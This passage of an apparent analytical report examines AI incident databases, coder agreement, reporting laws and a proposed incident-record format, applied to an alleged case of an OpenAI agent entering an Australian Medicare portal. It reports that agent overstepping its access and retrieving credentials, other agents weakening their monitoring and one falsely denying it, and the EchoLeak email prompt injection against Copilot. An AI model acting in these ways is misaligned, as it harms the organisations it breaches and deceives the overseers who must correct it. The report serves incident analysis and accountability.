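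It is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents came mainly from a system's design or from its operator:

| | Second coder: design | Second coder: operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: design | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First coder: operator | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 70 of the 100 incidents. If they had assigned the same totals at random, both would have said "design" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of incidents and "operator" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which researchers usually consider no better than fair. The first coder's labels would support the claim that "most AI incidents come from bad design", but the second coder attributes only half of them to design.

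Three recent studies report much better figures, but for different tasks. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, had two researchers decide whether incidents had happened at work. Wang and colleagues had two AI models from different companies answer six questions about each incident, including its root cause. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers and had engineers sort them by cause.

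| Study | What coders had to decide | What they had to go on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Did the incident happen at work? | Database entries and news stories | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues | Six questions, including which of 11 root causes applied | Summaries of public reports | 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the question |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Which of four technical categories caused the failure? | Logs, engineers' own reviews and internal records | 0.89 |

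The 0.89 is not a realistic target for a public database. Microsoft's engineers had only four categories, such as "infrastructure" and "model configuration". They could check the machines' records, and they used a rulebook the team had already revised after a trial. Most of the failures were things like timeouts, which few people have strong political views about. The figure also comes from relabelling just 31 of the 156 failures, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

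The coders in the ROGUE-AI project of Wang and colleagues had a harder task and less information. They disagreed about at least one label for 134 of the 253 incidents, and a third model settled those. When that model later relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the final labels, it chose the same root cause for 55 of them, a kappa of 0.70. It matched the final label on whether there had been an attacker for 66 of the 72, but kappa was slightly lower, at 0.68, because hardly any of these incidents had an attacker and a coder who always answered "no" would also have matched most of the time.

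Coders can also agree on a label that is wrong, or at least arbitrary. When several things had contributed to a failure, the Microsoft engineers chose whichever came first in the incident summary. That makes agreement easy, but the chosen cause then depends on how the summary was written. Wang and colleagues instead chose the cause closest to the agent's decision. Both are stopping rules, which set where the search for a cause ends. Two teams using different rules could each have perfect internal agreement (a kappa of 1) and still blame different things for the same incident.

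The labels a study uses also affect what it concludes. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues concluded that 83% of workplace AI incidents stem from a mismatch between the AI system and what workers want. They surveyed workers about 12 pairs of traits, such as "imaginative" or "practical". A language model then judged whether the system in each incident had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened anyway. With 12 pairs to choose from, a mismatch is easy to find. A study that used 12 kinds of management failure instead might have attributed just as many of the same incidents to bad management.

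They also attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, because developers in a survey preferred the trait that had caused trouble. But those developers had not necessarily built the systems involved, so the result is weak evidence about who caused any particular incident, though it is decent evidence that developers and workers want different things.

Database editors know about these problems. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two sets of labels, and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and harm is unavoidable. The database allows several sets of labels because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody seems to have measured agreement (kappa) between coders who hold opposite views of AI, though that figure would be the most relevant to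 why people draw opposite lessons.

### What companies volunteer

The people who could best explain an incident usually work for the company involved, and they rarely contribute to incident databases. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have used a tag for official responses from the companies that built or used a system. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many were reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers. Others were comments obtained by journalists or regulators, and these often blamed someone else. For example, after a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

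Only five reports were official responses that companies volunteered. They covered cases that would have been hard to deny, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist messages and a security robot running into a toddler. The companies promised to learn from these incidents but did not explain what they had learned.

Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one company had both built and used the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Fake nude images of schoolgirls in New Jersey prompted far more public action, although the database could not identify who made the images. There are too few cases to treat this pattern as established, but it is worth checking.

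### What the law requires

New laws could give officials better records, but they will add little to the public ones. Sidhu and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues describe the main duties as they stood in mid-2026:

| Law | Who reports, and what | Deadline | Status | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights to national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Due in August 2026, with a proposed delay for many duties to as late as December 2027 | No duty to combine or publish the reports |
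| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 | Individual reports stay confidential; the office owes lawmakers a yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
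| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of developers report the same kind of incidents to the state | 72 hours | From 2027 | Developers need not publish their reports |

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI. Australia's planned law would add another.

The narrow American definitions cover catastrophic harm, and death or injury from stolen models or a loss of control. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach fits none of these, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI has not said that the agent deceived it. The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring come closer, because one agent falsely denied what it had done. That denial would count only if it clearly made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI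 would be the first to judge this, and a company that considers the behaviour "benign" has a reason to conclude that it need not report it.

The design of reporting forms will also affect how companies explain incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves a definite answer for the final report. The OECD's proposed form asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers options such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. The Commission's open question lets the company choose how to explain the cause. The OECD's options make reports easier to compare, but they also give a company that wants to blame the user a ready-made way to do so.

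Mengesha and colleagues do not expect these laws to produce much more public data. California's yearly summary may provide an official count of the most serious incidents, but readers can't turn that count into a rate unless developers also disclose how much people use their models.

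## Designing an incident record that opposing readers can both use

A better incident record would let supporters and critics of AI each check the points they doubt. It could have eight fields. Several databases have some of these fields, but no public one appears to have all eight.

| Field | Distortion it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts, allegations and inferences, each with its source | Early claims harden into facts | Editors' time |
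| 2. At least two explanations, and what would tell them apart | Investigators stop at the first familiar cause | Access to logs, which may hold private data |
| 3. Dated evidence of what people knew beforehand | Hindsight bias | Searching old files by a fixed rule |
| 4. The decision, rated by people who do not know the result | Outcome bias | Extra reviewers |
| 5. Amount of use, near misses and safeguards that worked | Counts that look like rates | Companies must share figures they would rather keep |
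| 6. Replies from the parties | One side controls the account | Room for public relations |
| 7. Labels from coders with opposed views | The coder's opinion passes for a finding | Several coders for each incident |
| 8. A public history of changes | Corrections get lost | Very little |

### Facts, allegations and inferences

The first news stories about an incident often claim more than the evidence supports. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) stated the hack as fact in its headline. The prime minister had said that the agent got around blocks to reach non-public files, but Alexander Martin reported that the prime minister had not described the technique and that nobody had released the agent's logs. Five days later, Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that a model had breached "the nation's universal healthcare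 system", although the agent had entered a statistics portal.

Editors can limit this by sorting statements into facts, which documents show or both sides accept; allegations, which one party makes; and inferences, which somebody has drawn. Each statement needs a source.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 487 records that comes close to this. Kumar and colleagues admitted a record only if they could open a supporting source and quote the words that established the event, and they set aside another 52 leads that failed this test. The registry shows that a small team can apply such a rule to hundreds of incidents. But, as they point out, a quotation proves only that the source made the claim.

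The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues asks companies to describe what the system did and "avoid causal explanations". Suspected causes go in a separate part of the form. Companies also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this changes what readers conclude.

One objection is that nobody can fully separate facts from theories. Writing that "the agent got around a block" assumes there was a block. If the logs showed this, an editor could instead write that the server refused three requests and answered a fourth. Both sides could accept that sentence, although choosing those four requests out of hundreds still reflects a view about what matters. A workable rule is to rewrite a sentence until one reviewer from each side accepts it, and to list it as an allegation if they never both do.

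Editors should also explain why a field is blank. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that outsiders cannot get from information that nobody can get, for example because someone destroyed the logs or never kept any. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a company refused to release the information, which a critic can fairly hold against it, or whether the logs were lost, which may be nobody's fault.

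### At least two explanations

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) offers a way to record causes without overstating them. A coder selects a passage from a news report and links it to a label for the system's goal, its technology or a technical cause of the failure. The coder then marks the label "known" or "potential" and writes down the reason.

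Coders found an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident in the first 41 incidents they labeled, and they marked 51% of all labels "potential". The share was probably higher for causes alone, because the labels also covered each system's goal, which is nearly always known. The "potential" mark is useful because other editors can upgrade or downgrade it as evidence comes in, but it doesn't show which causes compete. Four potential causes could all be true, or one could rule out the other three.

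A record should therefore give at least two explanations and name something observable that they predict differently. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list the evidence investigators would need to test such explanations. They divide causes into how developers built the system, the situation it was in, and errors in how it noticed, understood, decided or acted. They match each kind of cause to activity logs, system documents or details of the tools the agent used.

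Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognized that they were not the user's and followed them anyway. The public reports fit both explanations. The model's written reasoning could help show which is correct, though such reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's actions.

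Logs often contain personal data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full one for investigators. Developers would also have to keep logs long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, so a 30-day limit might have left nothing to review.

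Requiring two explanations could create false balance, as when a broadcaster pairs a scientist with a crank. Editors can reduce this risk by including an explanation only if it makes a checkable prediction, and removing it if the prediction proves wrong. Egypt's proposed mechanical faults for EgyptAir flight 990 would have stayed in the record until American tests failed to reproduce the flight data with any of them. Editors can also attach rough odds to each explanation, as Scott Shambaugh did for the agent that attacked him.

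Adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, gives some reason to think opponents can agree on a test. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments, published in 1988, and traced most of the conflict to a detail of procedure. Both sets of results were sound, but Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them. However, Latham and Erez wanted to settle the question and could run new experiments, whereas the parties to an AI incident may not want a test or its answer.

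### Keeping the outcome from reviewers

Fields 3 and 4 use the procedures for judging foresight and decisions, which both need reviewers who do not know the outcome. Forensic scientists have studied how outside information affects examiners' judgments. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Two years later, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five fingerprint experts each a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case years before, but told them the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error. Three experts now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

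Five people is a tiny sample, but other studies had similar results. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 analysts the data from a DNA mixture in a rape case, without any details of the case. The original analysts had concluded that the suspect could be a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the data inconclusive. A 2019 review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found that details about the suspect or the crime affected examiners' conclusions in nine of 11 studies. Knowing an earlier examiner's decision affected their conclusions in all four studies that tested it.

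Some laboratories now have a case manager who knows the whole file and gives the examiner only what the task requires. The examiner writes down a conclusion before learning more and records any later change to it. An incident database could do the same, with one editor preparing the file and others rating the decision.

The forensic studies mostly show that context changes people's answers. They show less about how often hiding context leads to correct answers, because in real cases the truth is often unknown. People can also disagree about which context is irrelevant. A reviewer reading an agent's logs doesn't need to know whether the breach hurt anyone. But a company's earlier incidents help show what it should have foreseen, so the file on foresight should include them.

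### Use, near misses and safeguards that worked

Public sources seldom describe the safeguards around an AI agent, and the news rarely covers safeguards that work. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry, Kumar and colleagues found no information about how the safeguards had performed.

The registry does better at separating harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
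|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempted attacks in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaws that someone reported to the company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Recording harmful incidents separately from researchers' demonstrations corrects two errors. A critic who cites 487 harmful incidents would overstate the number by a factor of about 2.6. A defender who says that only 38% of agent incidents cause harm would also be wrong, because that share falls whenever researchers publish more demonstrations.

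An ideal record would also state how many times the company ran the system, how many similar attempts failed and what stopped them. Companies hold nearly all of this information, and they may withhold it or publish only the flattering parts. A database could ask every company for the same figures each quarter, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and print "asked in October, no answer" when a company doesn't reply. Readers could then see which companies had not answered, though only a law could compel them to.

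Protection from punishment might produce more reports. American aviation regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA's confidential system within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI companies could weaken accountability, especially if a company reported everything to shield itself. Lawmakers could limit the protection to prompt and complete reports of events that hurt nobody, and let regulators act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. They should keep penalties for concealment, like those regulators and prosecutors imposed on Cruise. Even so, a confidential report may contain an admission that a later victim would want to use in court.

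### Replies and labels from both sides

The AI Incident Database has collected rival accounts from the start. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains that the database attaches several reports to each incident partly because people often disagree about what a fair description would be. But the companies involved rarely add their own account.

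A record could reserve space for each party's reply. The official report on flight 302 linked to an outdated version of the American comments, so parties should upload their replies themselves and be able to replace them. To keep out advertising, editors could limit each reply to 300 words and require it to name the numbered statement it disputes.

Labels need a similar safeguard. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions, examples and procedures reduced disagreement between coders but did not remove it, partly because coders draw on their own cultural and personal experiences. A database can publish the remaining disagreements instead of settling them privately.

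Kumar and colleagues let readers see how much the doubtful labels matter. They marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent had acted, or had only been a target or given advice that a person followed. Of the 380 records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. Depending on how the debatable cases are settled, that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

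They did not measure how often coders agree, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. The forensic evidence on earlier decisions suggests that seeing those labels matters. Pittaras and McGregor's method has a related weakness, since coders look up how others labelled similar incidents and could copy an old mistake. Coders should work alone first and compare afterwards. Outside coders would also help with conflicts of interest. Kumar and colleagues, for example, disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

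To find coders with opposed views, editors could ask candidates whether they want AI development to slow down, then choose two who do and two who don't. Editors can then compare agreement within each camp with agreement between the camps. If kappa is 0.7 within both camps and 0.4 between them, the coders' views are probably affecting the labels. If it is 0.4 everywhere, the question is unclear or the sources give too little information.

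If a full record takes 40 hours, which is a guess, 100 records a year would need more than two full-time staff, so most records will have to include only the first and last fields. Editors should choose which incidents get full records by a fixed rule, such as every incident with a death, and add a random sample of the others. If they pick the incidents that interest them, the full records will be no more representative than the news.

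### A public history of changes

McGregor's original design left incidents untitled, because descriptions change as people learn more and because companies and nonprofits would struggle to agree on titles. The database has since added titles, which readers need to find anything. A change history is a better way to handle changing and disputed wording than leaving out titles. For each change, editors would record the date, old wording, new wording and reason.

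Parts of this design already exist. The registry gives each record a permanent number that it never reuses. Sidhu and colleagues' template links a company's initial, follow-up and final reports under one number. A correction process independent of the registry's owner was planned but not yet running when Kumar and colleagues finished collecting data in September 2026. Few readers will open a change history, so editors should put the most important correction at the top of the record.

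### The Medicare breach as a full record

The documents tabled in parliament bear on the dispute over whether this was a hack. According to Information Age, OpenAI told Services Australia in its September email that the model had found a way to make the server "carry out instructions" without an account or password. The model had also read parts of internal program files, and created and read back a small test file.

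Alexander Martin suggested that the files the agent wrote might be chart images, which the portal produced automatically whenever someone asked for a chart. That explanation does not fit a test file well. But the archived code he examined still shows that an upgrade in March 2025 added a login page and let guests in automatically, and that the site sent anyone looking for statistics to the guest entrance.

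This is what a record of the breach could contain. "Not disclosed" means that no public source seems to give the information.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Facts | (a) The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Canberra time, without an account or password. (b) It made the server carry out instructions, read internal files and wrote a test file. (c) The portal's code sent visitors to a guest entrance. (d) Services Australia confirmed a weakness on 15 September. |
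| 1. Allegations | (e) The agent met repeated refusals and found a way around them (the prime minister). (f) It retrieved credentials (OpenAI). (g) It opened no individual records (OpenAI and the government). |
| 1. Inference | (h) The agent came in through the guest entrance (from the archived code). |
| 2. Explanations | **A.** When stuck, the agent works around barriers it has recognised. **B.** The portal's set-up gave the agent no clear sign that it had to stop. **C.** OpenAI had left out safeguards that would have stopped it. |
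| 2. What would tell them apart | The logs. A predicts a refusal and then a change of method. B predicts no refusal before the agent got in. Repeating the task with the usual safeguards would test C. |
| 3. Known before 18 June | The national auditor had found Services Australia unprepared for a significant cyber incident. Guest access was visible in the site's code. OpenAI's earlier alerts about this model: not disclosed. |
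| 4. Decisions to rate | OpenAI gave the model internet access; its estimate of the risk is not disclosed. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August and wrote on 10 September. No blind rating yet. |
| 5. Use and safeguards | OpenAI reviewed billions of runs; how many could reach the open internet is not disclosed. Attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare failed. What separated the portal from patient records is not disclosed. |
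| 6. Replies | OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. The prime minister said OpenAI took "way too long", but later called it constructive and open, according to Xinhua. Services Australia did not comment on the archived code. |
| 7. Labels | None yet. The question for coders is whether the agent got past a barrier that it had reason to recognise. |
| 8. Changes | 10 September: OpenAI reports no evidence of access to credentials. 25 September: (c) and (h) added. End of September: OpenAI reports that the agent retrieved credentials. |

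All three explanations can be partly true. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, agents built on current models nearly always repeated the breach. This counts slightly against C, because it means the fault was probably not peculiar to one experimental model. But the simulations may have lacked some of the safeguards in the companies' own products.

Someone can now check the lessons people drew against the record:

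| Lesson | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should warn the affected organisation before they have all the facts. | Supported | OpenAI waited at least 29 days, and its email was still wrong about the credentials. |
| Agencies should act faster on outside warnings. | Supported | Nearly 36 hours passed before staff saw the email, and nine days before the prime minister's office heard. |
| The agent only read an open website. | Ruled out, if OpenAI's admission is accurate | Fact (b) |
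| Australia's defences were working well. | Ruled out for this portal | Nobody there appears to have noticed for 12 weeks, until OpenAI wrote. |
| The agent knew it was not allowed in. | Open | Nobody has published the logs. |
| Patients had a narrow escape. | Open | It depends on what separated the portal from their records. |
| Breaches like this are becoming more common. | Open | One case without a denominator cannot show a trend. |

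The record rules out the supporters' claim that the agent was just reading a website, but it does not yet show that the agent knowingly defied a refusal. Both sides should want the logs, which might show whether it did. The record does not settle whether Australia should fine or prosecute AI companies, which also depends on how people weigh safety against innovation and on what happens in other cases.

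### Testing the format

Researchers could test whether such a record helps. They would recruit supporters and critics of AI, ask for their views, and randomly give each person either a news account or the structured record of the same incident. They would then ask the same questions again. One could be how likely another AI agent is to break into a government system within a year. With invented numbers, the averages might look like this:

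| | Supporters, before and after | Critics, before and after | Gap, before and after | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News account | 20% → 22% | 60% → 68% | 40 → 46 points | +6 |
| Structured record | 20% → 25% | 60% → 62% | 40 → 37 points | −3 |

The effect of the record is the difference between the two changes, which is −3 − 6 = −9 points. If the changes in individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need about 2,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

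The record would probably be longer than the news account, so a third group should read the record's facts written as an ordinary article. Otherwise the researchers could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the extra information.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because a confusing record might move everyone towards 50%. The researchers could check for this by using an incident whose logs came out later and scoring the answers against those logs. Two careful readers can also reasonably end up further apart if they make different assumptions about how systems fail. So the researchers should also ask each reader which missing piece of evidence would most change their mind, and have people from the other side rate the lessons that reader draws. If the record works, more supporters and critics should name the same missing evidence, even if the gap stays the same.

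Nobody appears to have run this test. The nearest study is *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023). Each student in a class read ten incident summaries and studied the one that most grabbed their attention. They then answered questions in one or two words, including who was at least partly responsible. The exercise did not compare supporters with critics or one format with another, and such short answers left little room for a second cause.

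A shared incident record may only slightly narrow the gap between opposing readers. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other during the project. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close about 5% of the gap between the groups.
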